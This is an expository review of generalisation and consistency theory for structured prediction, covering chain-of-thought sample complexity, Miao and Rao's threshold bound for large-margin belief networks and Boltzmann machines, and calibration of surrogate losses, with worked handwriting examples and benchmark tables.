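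Handwriting data include a label for every letter, so the favourable column applies. Length contributes a factor of about ln 8 = 2.1 for an eight-letter word, and only 6.9 for a thousand tokens.

Work in 2026 has tried to remove the remaining logarithm. An early result eliminated the dependence on l, but its bound multiplied the VC dimension by the dual VC dimension, which swaps the roles of inputs and rules and can be much larger. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (July 2026) treats each complete string as a class, so the DS dimension of the resulting multi-class problem determines whether it is learnable. It was an open question how that dimension compares with the complexity of the next-step rule, and the paper gives a sharp rate in terms of the next-step class.

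*Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (November 2026) likewise counts a chain as wrong if any token is wrong. It aims for the best possible rate with bagging, a simple method that trains several predictors on random resamples of the data and combines their outputs. Since a chain of one token is an ordinary multi-class problem, chains in general can't be easier to learn than single labels. Other researchers have tried to measure how informative the visible steps are, and according to *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026), one line of work bounds the number of examples by a "chain-of-thought information measure" that depends on the class.

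### When no policy in the class is right

These length-free results assume that the class contains the true rule or distribution. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, dropped that assumption. They look for guarantees of the form

$$D_H^2(\text{learned},\text{true})\le C\cdot\min_{\pi}D_H^2(\pi,\text{true})+\text{a term that vanishes as } m \text{ grows},$$

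where D_H is the Hellinger distance between distributions over whole sequences and the minimum is over the class. The factor C measures how much training magnifies the unavoidable misfit.

For ordinary log-loss training, Rohatgi and colleagues prove that C is at most of order l ln(W)/δ, where W is an upper bound on the ratio between the true probability of a letter and the probability that any policy in the class gives it. With l = 8, W = 100 and δ = 0.05, this is about 740, so the guarantee is vacuous unless the best policy is within about 0.003 of the truth. Log-loss training does incur the 1/δ factor, but training on several separate portions of the data and comparing the resulting policies on held-out words removes it with little extra work, reducing C to about 37 in this example.

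The factor l does not go away. In some policy classes, the best policy has a squared distance of ε², but log-loss training ends up at about lε², however much data it gets. If ε² is 0.001, the result is about 0.008 for eight letters and on the order of 1 for a thousand.

Rohatgi and colleagues also prove that no method that fits the steps one after another can bring C below order l in general. This result is weaker than it sounds, because it uses a separate policy for every step, and in its example the best policy is within 2^{−l} of the truth. At l = 1,000, a misfit that small would be undetectable even if multiplied by a thousand.

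A different estimator avoids the magnification. It compares each policy with every rival through a bounded function of the ratio of their probabilities for whole sequences, and it achieves a constant C. However, it is hard to compute because it requires solving a minimisation with a maximisation inside it. Rohatgi and colleagues show that this difficulty is partly inherent for policies whose scores are linear in fixed features, like the letter-by-letter reader with a softmax output. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can achieve C = e^{(ln l)^{1−c}} for a constant c > 0, a factor that grows more slowly than any power of l. When each token has only two values, they can reduce C to about l/K in polynomial time for any constant K, but the running time rises steeply with K.

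## What does the threshold argument prove?

SEARN and DAgger bound the loss on whole outputs through the errors of a step-by-step classifier. Miao and Rao instead bound the exact-match error directly by the surrogate loss. They present this method as a general tool for one output or many and for any loss function.

Write φ(x, y) ≥ 0 for the surrogate loss of the correct output y. Suppose there is a threshold T > 0 such that φ(x, y) is at least T whenever the predictor gets the example wrong. Then

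$$P(\hat y(x)\neq y)\le\frac{1}{T}\,\mathbb{E}[\varphi(x,y)].$$

The proof is Markov's inequality. The 0-1 loss is 1 on a wrong prediction, where φ/T is at least 1, and 0 on a right one, where φ/T is at least 0. The loss therefore never exceeds φ/T, and averaging over examples gives the theorem.

T can be derived in one line for the standard losses. Let v be the correct output's score minus the highest score of any other output, so that v ≤ 0 whenever the prediction is wrong.

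- Logistic regression has the loss ln(1 + e^{−v}), which is at least ln 2 ≈ 0.69 on a mistake.
- AdaBoost, which combines many weak classifiers, has the loss e^{−v}, so T = 1.
- The structural SVM penalty for exact-match loss is max(0, 1 − v), so T = 1 again.

Conditional random fields also have a threshold of ln 2, however many outputs there are. If the predictor returns the most probable output and that output is wrong, the correct output has a probability of at most ½, so its loss is at least ln 2. This contradicts Miao and Rao's suspicion that the threshold is so small that the bounds become trivial.

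The problem with these models is their large expected loss. Suppose a model predicts the eight letters of a word separately, assigns 95% probability to its top prediction for each letter, and is right for exactly 95% of letters. Its expected log loss is at least 0.199 per letter and 1.59 per word. Dividing by ln 2 gives a bound of at least 2.29 on the exact-match error, which is actually 0.34. Miao and Rao chose the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − v), for their own models because it can reach zero when the model fits the data well.

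### Is this more than a surrogate bound?

The theorem's inequality is the familiar fact that a surrogate loss is never smaller than the task loss. Dividing φ by T gives a surrogate that is never smaller than the error count, and any surrogate that already has this property has T = 1. Wu and Zhu (2020), in *Multi-label classification*, make the same adjustment to the logistic loss by taking logarithms to base 2, which divides the loss by ln 2.

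The theorem is still useful as a recipe. Many predictors return the output with the lowest surrogate loss. For these predictors, T is a lower bound on the loss of every output except the one returned, and one can look for such a lower bound even when the loss does not have the form of a margin.

The bound is an equality only if the loss is exactly T on every mistake and zero on everything else, although Miao and Rao say that their analysis "holds tight". If a reader misreads one word in ten with a hinge loss of 9 and reads the rest with no loss, the bound is 0.9. Capping the loss at T would lower the bound to 0.1 and keep the theorem true, but the capped loss is no longer convex. The theorem directly covers only exact-match loss. It also does not involve the sample size m, so a separate argument has to bound the expected surrogate loss from the training data.

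### Labels in a fixed order

Miao and Rao built two models based on the theorem. Both predict l yes-or-no labels, such as "beach" and "sunset" for a photograph, with each label coded as +1 or −1.

A large margin sigmoid belief network puts the labels in a fixed order. A score a_i rates label i using the input and the labels before it, and z_i = y_i a_i is positive when the label agrees with its score. The score can contain products of any earlier labels, so every label may depend on all those before it. The loss is

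$$\varphi(x,y)=\sum_{i=1}^{l}\max(0,\,1-z_i),$$

and the predictor returns the output with the lowest loss.

Two smudged letters might each be n or u. The first letter's score is 0.2 higher for n than for u. The second letter's score is 0.1 higher for u if the first letter is read as n, but 3 higher for n if the first is read as u.

| Reading | Loss on the first letter | Loss on the second letter | Total |
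|---|---|---|---|
| nn | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.9 |
| nu | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.7 |
| un | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| uu | 1.2 | 4 | 5.2 |

The predictor returns "un", although choosing one letter at a time would have given "nu". If the correct word is not "un", the predictor's loss is above 1.

This holds in general, with T = 1. Suppose the prediction ŷ differs from the correct output y, and let i be the first label in the order where they differ. All earlier labels agree, so a_i is the same for both outputs, and z_i has opposite signs for the two outputs. One of them therefore has z_i ≤ 0 and a loss of at least 1. If that output is y, the proof is done. If it is ŷ, then y also has a loss of at least 1, because ŷ has the lowest loss of any output.

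Miao and Rao treat only two-valued labels, but the argument extends to the 26 letters of the handwriting task. Each letter has a hinge loss on its lead over the other 25. At the first wrong letter, the correct and predicted letters are compared using the same scores. They cannot both have the highest score, so at least one has a hinge loss of at least 1.

Miao and Rao do not mention that the proof also gives the same guarantee for a greedy reader, which follows the sign of each score. If the correct output has a loss below 1, every z_i is positive, and the greedy reader finds that output. A better search can therefore help only on examples that the bound already counts as possible mistakes.

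### Links without an order

A Boltzmann machine is a network of two-valued units with symmetric links. The large margin version does not order its labels, so a term that links two labels counts towards the z of both. The proof above then fails because when two linked labels are both wrong, their product y_i y_j is unchanged, and the link term has the same value for the correct and incorrect outputs.

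Miao and Rao, in *Large Margin Boltzmann Machines*, the 2009 paper that first stated the theorem, handle this by splitting z_i for a wrong label i into two sums. A_1 collects the terms that change sign between y and ŷ, and A_0 collects those that stay the same. Then z_i is A_0 + A_1 for the correct output and A_0 − A_1 for the prediction. One of these is at most A_0, so, as before, the loss of the correct output is at least 1 − A_0. Terms that link a label only to the input always change sign, so A_0 contains nothing but links between labels. If each feature is at most 1 in size, this gives

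$$T=\min_i\,\max\Big(0,\;1-\sum_{j\in S_i}|w_j|\Big),$$

where S_i is the set of terms that link label i to other labels. The 2010 paper restates the threshold with squared weights, a change that its proof does not justify, so the 2009 form is the safer one.

Suppose eight letters are each n or u, and a weight of c on every link rewards equal neighbours. Most letters have two neighbours, so the threshold is T = 1 − 2c. At c = 0.2 the threshold is 0.6, and the bound is 1.67 times the expected loss. At c = 0.5 the threshold is zero and the theorem gives no bound.

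The guarantee can fail when links are strong. For example, suppose c = 1 and every image favours n by 0.01. The model then predicts "nnnnnnnn". If the correct word is "uuuuuuuu", the loss is only 0.02, although all eight letters are wrong. Joint prediction is most valuable when labels depend strongly on one another, but a model that captures this dependence with strong links loses its guarantee.

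Miao and Rao respond by adding a penalty on the link weights in training. In 2009 they compared training with and without this penalty on four benchmarks with several labels per example. Their accuracy measure divides the number of labels that are both predicted and correct by the number that are predicted or correct.

| Dataset | Labels | Independent SVMs | Structural SVM | Boltzmann, no link penalty | Boltzmann, link penalty |
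|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 6 | 0.567 | 0.619 | 0.681 | 0.682 |
| Mediamill10 | 10 | 0.636 | 0.589 | 0.603 | 0.731 |
| Yeast | 14 | 0.498 | 0.337 | 0.329 | 0.504 |
| Mediamill50 | 50 | 0.480 | none after 10 hours | 0.044 | 0.480 |

The penalty makes a large difference on three of the four datasets, and Miao and Rao suggest that T may be the key factor behind generalisation. But they did not report the values of T, and any penalty that limits overfitting could have the same effect. On Mediamill50 the penalised model is exactly as accurate as independent classifiers, so the penalty may have switched off most of the links there.

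### Small losses add up

Both models add up the losses of the parts. Suppose an output has 20 parts and the predictor gets every one right with z_i = 0.95. Each part has a hinge loss of 0.05, so the total is 1. The bound is therefore vacuous even though the predictor makes no mistakes.

Every label that is wrong given correct earlier labels adds at least 1 to the loss, so the expected loss is at least lε, where ε is the average error rate after correct prefixes. For independent classifiers, which are a sigmoid belief network without links, the bound is therefore at least the average number of wrong labels. Wu and Zhu trained such classifiers with the hinge loss on six datasets, and their results show how large this minimum is.

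| Dataset | Labels | Hamming loss | Exact-match error | Lowest possible threshold bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 5 | 0.180 | 0.529 | 0.90 |
| Scene | 6 | 0.103 | 0.372 | 0.62 |
| Emotions | 6 | 0.202 | 0.712 | 1.21 |
| Enron | 53 | 0.047 | 0.857 | 2.49 |
| RCV1 (subset) | 101 | 0.027 | 0.921 | 2.73 |
| Bibtex | 159 | 0.013 | 0.810 | 2.07 |

Only the Image and Scene bounds could be below 1, and only if nearly every correct label had a margin of 1 or more.

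Replacing the sum with the largest loss of any part would fix the example with 20 parts, since the bound would fall from 1 to 0.05. The proof for ordered labels still gives T = 1 if the predictor minimises the largest loss instead of the total. Wu and Zhu studied this surrogate for classifiers without links. It has a better bound on exact-match error, but training with it raised exact-match accuracy only on the RCV1 subset, from 0.079 to 0.111, and on Bibtex, from 0.190 to 0.198. Accuracy fell on the other four datasets, including Scene, where it dropped from 0.628 to 0.515. Wu and Zhu attribute this pattern to the number of labels, since the bound for the summed loss worsens more as labels are added, though Enron, with 53 labels, is a partial exception.

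### From expected loss to training data

To bound the expected loss, Miao and Rao add up the Rademacher complexities of the parts (their Lemma 7). They then state that the expected loss of the trained weights exceeds the best possible by at most a constant times B‖w_o‖√(ln(1/δ)/m), where w_o is the best weight vector and B bounds the norm of the feature vector for all parts combined. The bound for Boltzmann machines has the extra factor of √v mentioned earlier, where v is the number of labels in the largest linked group, although the 2010 formula has v inside the logarithm.

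Lemma 7 falls short of this rate by a factor of √l, or 2.8 for eight letters, because it bounds each part's complexity separately and so lets every part use the entire weight budget Λ. If each part's features have length r, each part's complexity is at most Λr/√m, and the l parts add up to lΛr/√m. The stated theorem has B = r√l, which gives √l·Λr/√m. Lei and colleagues found the same looseness in multi-class bounds that add up complexities class by class.

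Vector contraction keeps the parts of the loss together but still gives a factor of l. A sum of l hinge losses can change by up to √l times the Euclidean change in the scores, and the scores together have a complexity of √l·Λr/√m. The product is l·Λr/√m, with an extra √2 from Maurer's inequality. This is why Wu and Zhu's exact-match bound for the summed loss is linear in the number of labels, as is the corresponding bound in *ProML* (2026), a paper on multi-label learning. Foster and Rakhlin's inequality gives a worse result here because the summed loss can change by up to l times the largest change in any score, and the inequality multiplies this by a further factor of about √l.

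The stability argument, which Mustafa and colleagues used for the max-margin penalty, does remove it. In the ordered model each weight belongs to one part, so moving the weights by a distance D changes the total loss by at most BD. The loss is convex, and training with a suitable penalty on ‖w‖² then gives, on average over training samples,

$$\mathbb{E}[\varphi(\hat w)]\le\mathbb{E}[\varphi(w_o)]+\frac{2\sqrt2\,B\,\|w_o\|}{\sqrt m}.$$

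So the claimed rate is right for sigmoid belief networks, at least on average. For Boltzmann machines, the same argument introduces a factor of v instead of √v, because one weight can affect the losses of v labels.

The added term is still large. If each part's features have length 1, a margin of 1 requires weights of length at least 1 for that part. With the shortest such weights, B and ‖w_o‖ are both √8 for eight letters, and the added term is 0.92 with 600 training words. For the Scene dataset, which has six labels and 1,211 training images, it is 0.49. Real data would need longer weights, which increase the term in proportion.

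### Does the search algorithm matter?

Miao and Rao say that their bound "is not affected by the inference algorithm", unlike the bounds for structural SVMs. They point to *Structured Learning with Approximate Inference* (2007), where Kulesza and Pereira found two ways a learner can fail when it uses an approximate search.

Approximate search may make a learnable task impossible to learn. Suppose the first of three smudged images could be n or u, the second u or v, and the third v or n, and a model rewards each pair of images for having the same letter. At most one pair can agree. A common approximation, linear programming relaxation, can make every image half one letter and half the other, which earns half of each reward. With rewards of 4, 3 and 3, the best real reading scores 4, but the fractional one scores 5. The relaxation still looks good by the usual standard, because its score is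 never more than 1.5 times the true best.

A training set can have three examples in which the largest reward falls on a different pair each time and the correct reading makes that pair agree. Equal weights on the three pairs then get every example right with exact search, but no weights do so with the relaxation. Ranking the pairs correctly in all three examples requires each weight to be more than three quarters of each of the others. Half the total reward in each example then exceeds ½(4 + 2.25 + 2.25) = 4.25 times the weight of the pair with the largest reward, but that pair's reward is only 4 times its weight.

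Approximate search may also make the training algorithm fail. Kulesza and Pereira constructed a network of four strongly linked labels in which loopy belief propagation gives about 9% too much weight to the evidence for two of them. With the weights (1, −1), loopy belief propagation still predicts both examples in the training set correctly. But the perceptron changes the weights by (−0.05, +0.05) in every pass through the data, so it keeps moving away from this solution forever. With exact search, it would have succeeded.

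Kulesza and Pereira also proved two positive results for the relaxation by treating it as exact search over a larger set of outputs that includes the fractional ones. If the correct output outscores every other output in that set by a margin of ρ, the perceptron makes at most (R/ρ)² mistakes, as in Collins's analysis. McAllester's PAC-Bayes bound also holds if the maximum in its training term includes the fractional outputs. So the relaxation makes the bound worse mainly by adding outputs that the correct one has to outscore.

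Miao and Rao's models avoid the second failure. Their training loss compares each label with the correct values of its neighbours, so training requires no search. This is also why the Boltzmann machine took 0.24 seconds to train on Scene, while the structural SVM took 82 seconds. Sontag, Meshi and colleagues likewise showed in *More data means less inference* (2011) that learning can avoid intractable search when the distribution of inputs is rich enough.

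The threshold proof does depend on prediction, because it uses the fact that ŷ has the lowest loss. This requirement is mild for the ordered model. Any search that starts from the greedy output and accepts only improvements keeps T = 1, since a correct output with a loss below 1 is the greedy output and no other output has a loss that low. The claim of independence fails for Boltzmann machines, because a search that stops at an output with a higher loss than the correct one can make a mistake while φ is zero. In their own 2009 experiments, Miao and Rao found that exact integer programming always outperformed the linear relaxation for these models.

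For the ordered model, Miao and Rao also give an exact search, a form of branch and bound, with a guarantee on its running time. The algorithm goes through the labels in order and first tries the value that the score favours. Every step against the score adds at least 1 to the loss. The algorithm abandons any partial output whose loss reaches a limit S, so it never completes an output with S or more such steps, and it visits at most on the order of l^S states. It finds the best output whenever the correct output has a loss below S. By Markov's inequality, the correct output has a loss below S with probability at least 1 − E[φ]/S.

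Here, a low expected loss also makes prediction fast. With 50 labels there are about 10^15 possible outputs, but if the expected loss is 0.5, a limit of S = 2 leaves at most 51 complete outputs to check and succeeds at least 75% of the time. Guaranteeing 90% success takes S = 5 and up to 251,176 complete outputs. On a collection of news stories with many topic labels, the search ran several orders of magnitude faster than linear programming. Its running time grew exponentially with the number of labels for a model with random weights, but much more slowly for a trained one.

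### Is the bound tighter than SEARN's?

Miao and Rao call SEARN's bound "rather loose" compared with theirs because it multiplies the classifiers' average loss by a logarithm of the output length. They do not mention that their own loss is a sum over the l parts, so it already contains the factor l that is explicit in SEARN's theorem. The remaining difference in that term is a factor of 2 ln l, and Daumé and colleagues note that other methods can remove the logarithm.

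Neither bound is always smaller. If a model gets the 20 parts right with a hinge loss of 0.05 each, the threshold bound is 1. If SEARN's classifiers also make no mistakes and its initial policy is perfect, only the last term of its theorem remains, and it is 0.20 for exact-match loss. If every part instead has a margin of at least 1, the threshold bound is 0 and SEARN's is still 0.20.

### The Scene experiment

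The main test in the 2010 paper used the Scene dataset, with 1,211 training and 1,196 test images. Each image has 294 colour features and any combination of six labels: beach, sunset, autumn leaves, field, urban and mountain. Miao and Rao linked all six labels in a sigmoid belief network and compared it with independent classifiers, with and without tuned decision thresholds, and with structural SVMs on a chain and on a fully linked graph.

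A version with a kernel did best on all five measures, including exact match and Hamming loss. Versions without a kernel still beat the tuned classifiers on the measures that score each image as a whole. Among the structural SVMs, the fully linked graph did better than the chain, which did better than independent linear classifiers. So the links between labels helped, whatever the training method.

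The experiment is a weak test of the theory. Six labels have only 64 combinations, so a program can check them all without the fast search. With so few combinations, treating each one as a separate class works well. In the 2009 comparison, that approach had the highest accuracy on Scene, 0.704 against 0.682 for the penalised Boltzmann machine. Miao and Rao also did not compute their bound for any of the models.

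## Does a low training loss lead to a low error on the task itself?

Training minimises a surrogate loss on m examples, but the goal is a low task loss on new inputs. Two gaps separate these losses. The sampling gap is the difference between the surrogate loss on the training data and its expected value on new examples. Margin bounds such as that of Cortes and colleagues limit this gap, which shrinks as m grows. The surrogate gap is the difference between the expected surrogate loss and the expected task loss, and more data does not shrink it.

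The surrogate gap does no harm when the surrogate loss is close to zero, because a surrogate loss of this kind is never smaller than the task loss. But the surrogate loss can't get close to zero on ambiguous inputs. If a smudge is an n 60% of the time and a u 40%, every predictor has a positive expected loss on it. It then matters whether the scores with the lowest expected surrogate loss also give the predictions with the lowest expected task loss. A surrogate is consistent if they do for every distribution of the data. For two classes, the hinge loss and the logistic loss are both consistent.

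### Three words and the max-margin loss

Suppose a smudged image shows "tin" with probability 0.45, "tug" with probability 0.20 or "hog" with probability 0.35. "Tin" and "hog" differ in all three letters, and "tug" differs from each of them in two. Reading the image as "tin" gives 0.20 × 2 + 0.35 × 3 = 1.45 wrong letters on average. "Tug" gives 1.60 and "hog" 1.75, so "tin" is the best answer.

The max-margin Markov network penalty is the largest value, over all words, of the number of wrong letters in a word minus the amount by which the correct word's score exceeds that word's.

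| Scores for tin, tug, hog | Penalty if "tin" is correct | Penalty if "tug" is correct | Penalty if "hog" is correct | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 0 | 0 | 4 | 6 | 2.9 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2.6 |

The scores that favour "tug" have the lower expected penalty, and no other scores do better. Adding the penalties for any two words cancels the leads, so the sum is at least twice the number of letters in which the words differ. This sum is at least 6 for "tin" and "hog", and at least 4 for each of the other pairs. If these three inequalities are weighted by 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05 and added, each word's penalty is weighted by its probability, which gives a minimum expected penalty of 2.6. A model given max-margin training with unlimited data therefore predicts "tug" for this smudge, although it is the least likely of the three words.

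The same scores are optimal whenever no word has a probability above one half. With probabilities of 0.36, 0.30 and 0.34, "tug" would be the right answer, averaging only 1.40 wrong letters because it shares a letter with each of the others. Max-margin training gives the same answer in both cases.

If three candidate words have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, then under exact-match loss, scoring the likeliest word t above the others raises the expected max-margin loss from 1 to 1 + 0.2t, so the loss is lowest when all three words tie. In *Consistent Structured Prediction with Max-Min Margin Markov Networks*, Nowak-Vila, Bach and Rudi (2020) cite a general result from 2007 that the max-margin loss is consistent for exact-match loss only if, for every input, one output has a probability above one half. They argue that structured problems essentially never meet this condition because they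 have so many outputs. For example, if each letter of an eight-letter word can be identified independently with 90% certainty, the most likely word has a probability of only 0.43.

The condition is milder for Hamming loss if the model scores each letter separately. The largest penalty over all words is then the sum of the largest penalties for each letter, so it is enough for the best letter at each position to have a probability above one half. If the model also scores links between letters, the penalty no longer splits this way.

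### How far the surrogate loss has to fall

Even a consistent surrogate can be a poor guide to the task loss if a tiny excess surrogate loss can occur with a large excess task loss. The excess is the amount by which an expected loss exceeds the lowest possible one. The calibration function H(ε) is the smallest excess surrogate loss possible when the excess task loss is at least ε, taken over all scores and all distributions over the outputs of one input. A surrogate is consistent if H(ε) is positive for every ε > 0, and larger values make it a better guide.

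For two classes, the hinge loss has H(ε) = ε and the logistic loss has H(ε) ≈ ε²/2. To guarantee an error rate within 0.1 of the best possible, the hinge loss must therefore be within 0.1 of its minimum, and the logistic loss within 0.005. Replacing H with a convex function that lies below it extends the guarantee from single inputs to averages over inputs, because the average of a convex function is at least its value at the average.

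### Regression followed by decoding

Ciliberto, Rudi and Rosasco (2017), in *A Consistent Regularization Approach for Structured Prediction*, avoid margins altogether. They look for a map ψ from outputs to vectors, and a matrix V, that turn the task loss into an inner product:

$$L(z,y)=\langle\psi(z),V\psi(y)\rangle.$$

Every loss on a finite set of outputs has this form, because ψ(y) can have one coordinate per output and V can be the table of losses. Hamming loss needs far fewer coordinates. For a sequence of eight letters, ψ(y) can hold 8 × 26 = 208 zeros and ones that mark the letter at each position, plus one constant entry.

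Given an input x, the expected loss of predicting z is ⟨ψ(z), Vg\*(x)⟩, where g\*(x) is the average of ψ(y) over the possible correct outputs. For Hamming loss, g\*(x) lists the probability of each letter at each position. The method first estimates g\* by ordinary regression, then predicts the z with the lowest estimated expected loss.

1. Learn a function g that predicts ψ(y) from x with the smallest squared error.
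2. Decode by returning the output z that minimises ⟨ψ(z), Vg(x)⟩.

Kernel ridge regression makes it unnecessary to compute ψ. As in localised structured prediction, the regression weights the training examples by their similarity to x, and decoding returns the output z with the smallest weighted loss Σ α_i(x)L(z, y_i). Under Hamming loss, decoding picks the letter with the largest total weight at each position across the 600 training words, so it can return a word that is not among them. Under exact-match loss, it picks the whole word with the largest total weight, so it returns an unseen word only if every training word has a total weight below zero.

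The link between regression error and task loss takes a few lines. For one input, let z be the decoded output and z\* the best one. The excess loss is

$$\langle\psi(z)-\psi(z^*),Vg^*\rangle=\langle\psi(z)-\psi(z^*),V(g^*-g)\rangle+\langle\psi(z)-\psi(z^*),Vg\rangle.$$

The last term is at most zero, because decoding chose z to minimise ⟨ψ(z), Vg⟩. The other term is at most 2c‖g − g\*‖, where c is the norm of V times the greatest length of any ψ(y). An average distance is at most the square root of the average squared distance, and for squared error that average is exactly the excess surrogate loss. This gives the comparison inequality

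$$\text{excess task loss}\le 2c\,\sqrt{\text{excess squared error}}.$$

If the kernel's function space contains g\*, ridge regression with a penalty of strength m^{−1/2} has an excess squared error that falls like m^{−1/2}. The bound on the excess task loss depends on the square root of that error, so it falls like m^{−1/4}, and halving it takes 16 times as much data, or 9,600 words instead of 600. If the function space does not contain g\*, the method still converges to the best possible loss for every distribution as long as the kernel is flexible enough, as a Gaussian kernel is, but no single rate holds for all distributions.

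The same theorems cover many infinite output sets. *A General Framework for Consistent Structured Prediction with Implicit Loss Embeddings* (2020) gives conditions that make it easier to check whether a loss has the inner-product form, and shows that most commonly used losses do. It also shows that other regression algorithms can replace kernel ridge regression, with the same statistical guarantees and less computation.

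### Exact-match loss and Hamming loss

The comparison inequality hides the number of outputs in c. Osokin, Bach and Lacoste-Julien (2017), in *On Structured Prediction Theory with Calibrated Convex Surrogate Losses*, point out that with one coordinate per output, c is exponentially large even for Hamming loss. With N possible outputs and yes-or-no parts, it is N/2. They analysed the surrogate

$$\frac{1}{2N}\sum_z\big(h(x,z)+L(z,y)\big)^2,$$

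which trains the score of each output towards minus its loss, and calculated how it behaves for several losses. The numbers below are for l = 50 yes-or-no parts and ε = 0.1.

| Task loss | Scores allowed | H(ε) | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | One free score per output | ε²/4N | 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| Hamming | One free score per output | ε²/4N to ε²/2N | at most 4.4 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| Hamming | Sum of one score per part | ε²/8l | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ |

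Hamming loss is therefore tractable only if the scores share its structure, with each output's score built from the scores of its parts. If every output has its own independent score, two wrong scores out of 10¹⁵ can cause a mistake while hardly affecting the average. A wrong part score affects the average more, because it shifts the scores of all the outputs at once.

Osokin and colleagues then calculated the number of training examples by having stochastic gradient descent use each example once. Ignoring constants that depend on the data, their formula gives N⁴/ε⁴ examples for exact-match loss and l⁸/ε⁴ for Hamming loss with part scores. The factor ε⁻⁴ corresponds to the same m^{−1/4} rate as before. Although l⁸ is polynomial in l, it is still large, at about 4 × 10¹³ when l = 50.

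For exact-match loss, H(ε) is tiny partly because of the scale of the surrogate loss. Subtracting 1 from every score changes no prediction, but it lowers the surrogate loss of an untrained model from about ½ to 1/2N. The required precision is then about ε²/2 of the remaining loss, which doesn't depend on N. However, N still affects the size of the function to be learned. If every word is nearly certain for some image, exact-match loss requires N different probability functions, each of at least a fixed norm, and their combined norm grows like √N. For eight-letter words that means 209 billion functions, whereas Hamming loss requires 208, one for each letter at each position, and every training word supplies an example for each of the eight positions. The choice of task loss can therefore determine whether a model trained on 600 words learns anything about a new one.

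*A General Theory for Structured Prediction with Smooth Convex Surrogates* (2019) gives a simpler version of the good case. It considers Hamming loss over l yes-or-no parts, with a separate classifier for each part and the sum of their losses as the surrogate. The calibration function is then exactly l times that of one binary classifier. For example, if the summed loss of eight logistic classifiers is within 0.04 of its minimum, their Hamming loss is guaranteed to be within 0.1 of the best. The 0.04 is the binary requirement of 0.005 for each of the eight letters.

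An inconsistent surrogate can sometimes be the better choice. Osokin and colleagues considered a loss that puts weight η on exact match and the rest on predicting the right block of outputs, such as all words with the same first letter. If the model gives every word in a block the same score, its surrogate cannot guarantee an excess below η/2, but above that level H depends on the number of blocks (26 for first letters) instead of the number of words.

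### Changing the margin

Nowak-Vila and colleagues repaired the max-margin loss instead of abandoning it. Their max-min loss compares the correct output with a whole probability distribution q over outputs, where the original compares it with one rival at a time:

$$S(h,y)=\max_q\Big[\min_z\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim q}L(z,y')+\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim q}h(x,y')\Big]-h(x,y).$$

The first term is the expected loss that the best single prediction would have if q were the true distribution. In the three-word example, the scores 3, 1, 0 now have an expected loss of 1.45 and the scores 0, 1, 0 have 1.60, so the loss favours "tin". In general, the lowest expected max-min loss equals the lowest expected task loss.

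The comparison inequality is linear, so the excess task loss is at most C times the excess max-min loss. For exact-match loss, C is the number of outputs, but for Hamming loss with separate letter scores, C is 26 regardless of word length. Because the inequality has no square root, the rate improves from m^{−1/4} to m^{−1/2}. At 600 words, ignoring constants, this lowers the rate from 0.20 to 0.04.

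The better rate requires a different assumption, that the kernel's function space contains the function mapping each input to its ideal scores. Those scores jump wherever the best output changes, so a space of smooth functions can contain this function only if the data leave a gap around the jumps. The theorem therefore depends on inputs rarely being ambiguous.

Training is also harder because each step has to approximately solve the game between q and z. For a chain, this takes repeated passes along the word, each requiring about as much computation as one run of the Viterbi algorithm.

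### Faster rates when close calls are rare

The regression approach can also benefit when one output is clearly better than the others. Regression estimates the probabilities in g\*(x) precisely, but decoding needs only enough precision to pick the right output. If "tin" has an expected loss of 1.45 and its closest rival 1.60, decoding still picks "tin" despite a small error in the probabilities.

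*Fast Rates for Structured Prediction* (Cabannes, Bach and Rudi, 2021) shows when an inexact estimate still leads to the best output. Let F be the set of vectors for which two or more outputs tie. If the estimate g(x) is closer to g\*(x) than g\*(x) is to F, decoding returns the best output and the excess loss on that input is zero. Only inputs for which g\*(x) is near F can therefore add excess loss, and the convergence rates depend on how common those inputs are.

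- If g\*(x) always stays at least some fixed distance from F, the expected excess loss falls exponentially in m.
- If the probability of coming within t of F is at most a constant times t^α, the rate is a power of m that improves as α grows. Going through the ordinary comparison inequality would at most double the exponent, however large α is.

Cabannes and colleagues suggest that image classification meets the stronger condition, since an image arguably determines its class. Their theorems also assume that g\* is smooth. If labels are certain and g\* is continuous, there must be a gap in the data between images of an n and images of a u. Handwriting probably has no such gap, so the weaker condition is more realistic.

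For kernel ridge regression, the exponent of 1/m is (q − p)(1 + α)/(2q + σ), where q measures the smoothness of g\*, and p and σ depend on the kernel and the inputs. Any bounded kernel allows p = ½ and σ = 1, so the best smoothness, q = 1, gives an exponent of (1 + α)/6. This is worse than the old 1/4 at α = 0, equals it at α = ½ and reaches 1 at α = 5. The constant in the general theorem also matters, because it grows like α^α. These rates are for the excess task loss, whereas Li and Liu's 1/m rate is for the sampling gap for smooth surrogates.

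### Guarantees for a restricted class of models

Consistency compares a model with the best of all possible functions. In *Structured Prediction with Stronger Consistency Guarantees* (2023), Mao, Mohri and Zhong instead compare it with the best model in a given class. They also prove that the whole family of surrogates that take the largest penalty over wrong outputs, including structural SVMs and max-margin Markov networks, is inconsistent when there are more than two outputs. Their definition requires consistency for every task loss, so a surrogate that fails for one task loss counts as inconsistent. Osokin and colleagues note that the max-margin loss is consistent for some special task losses, such as the distance between three ordered classes.

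The voted conditional random field proposed by Cortes and colleagues is also inconsistent, even though its objective includes the task loss. An ordinary conditional random field learns probabilities, so it goes wrong only if it returns the most likely word when the task loss is Hamming loss. If "tin", "tug" and "hog" have probabilities 0.36, 0.30 and 0.34, it would return "tin", although "tug" has a lower expected Hamming loss. Choosing the word with the lowest expected loss under the learned probabilities fixes this.

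Mao and colleagues' replacement, the structured logistic loss, gives credit to every output in proportion to its similarity to the correct one:

$$-\sum_{y'}\big(1-L(y',y)\big)\ln\frac{e^{h(x,y')}}{\sum_{y''}e^{h(x,y'')}}.$$

If the hypothesis class contains a function that gives the best scores for every input, the excess task loss is at most twice the square root of the excess in this loss. For more limited classes, the bound has extra terms, called minimizability gaps, that training cannot remove.

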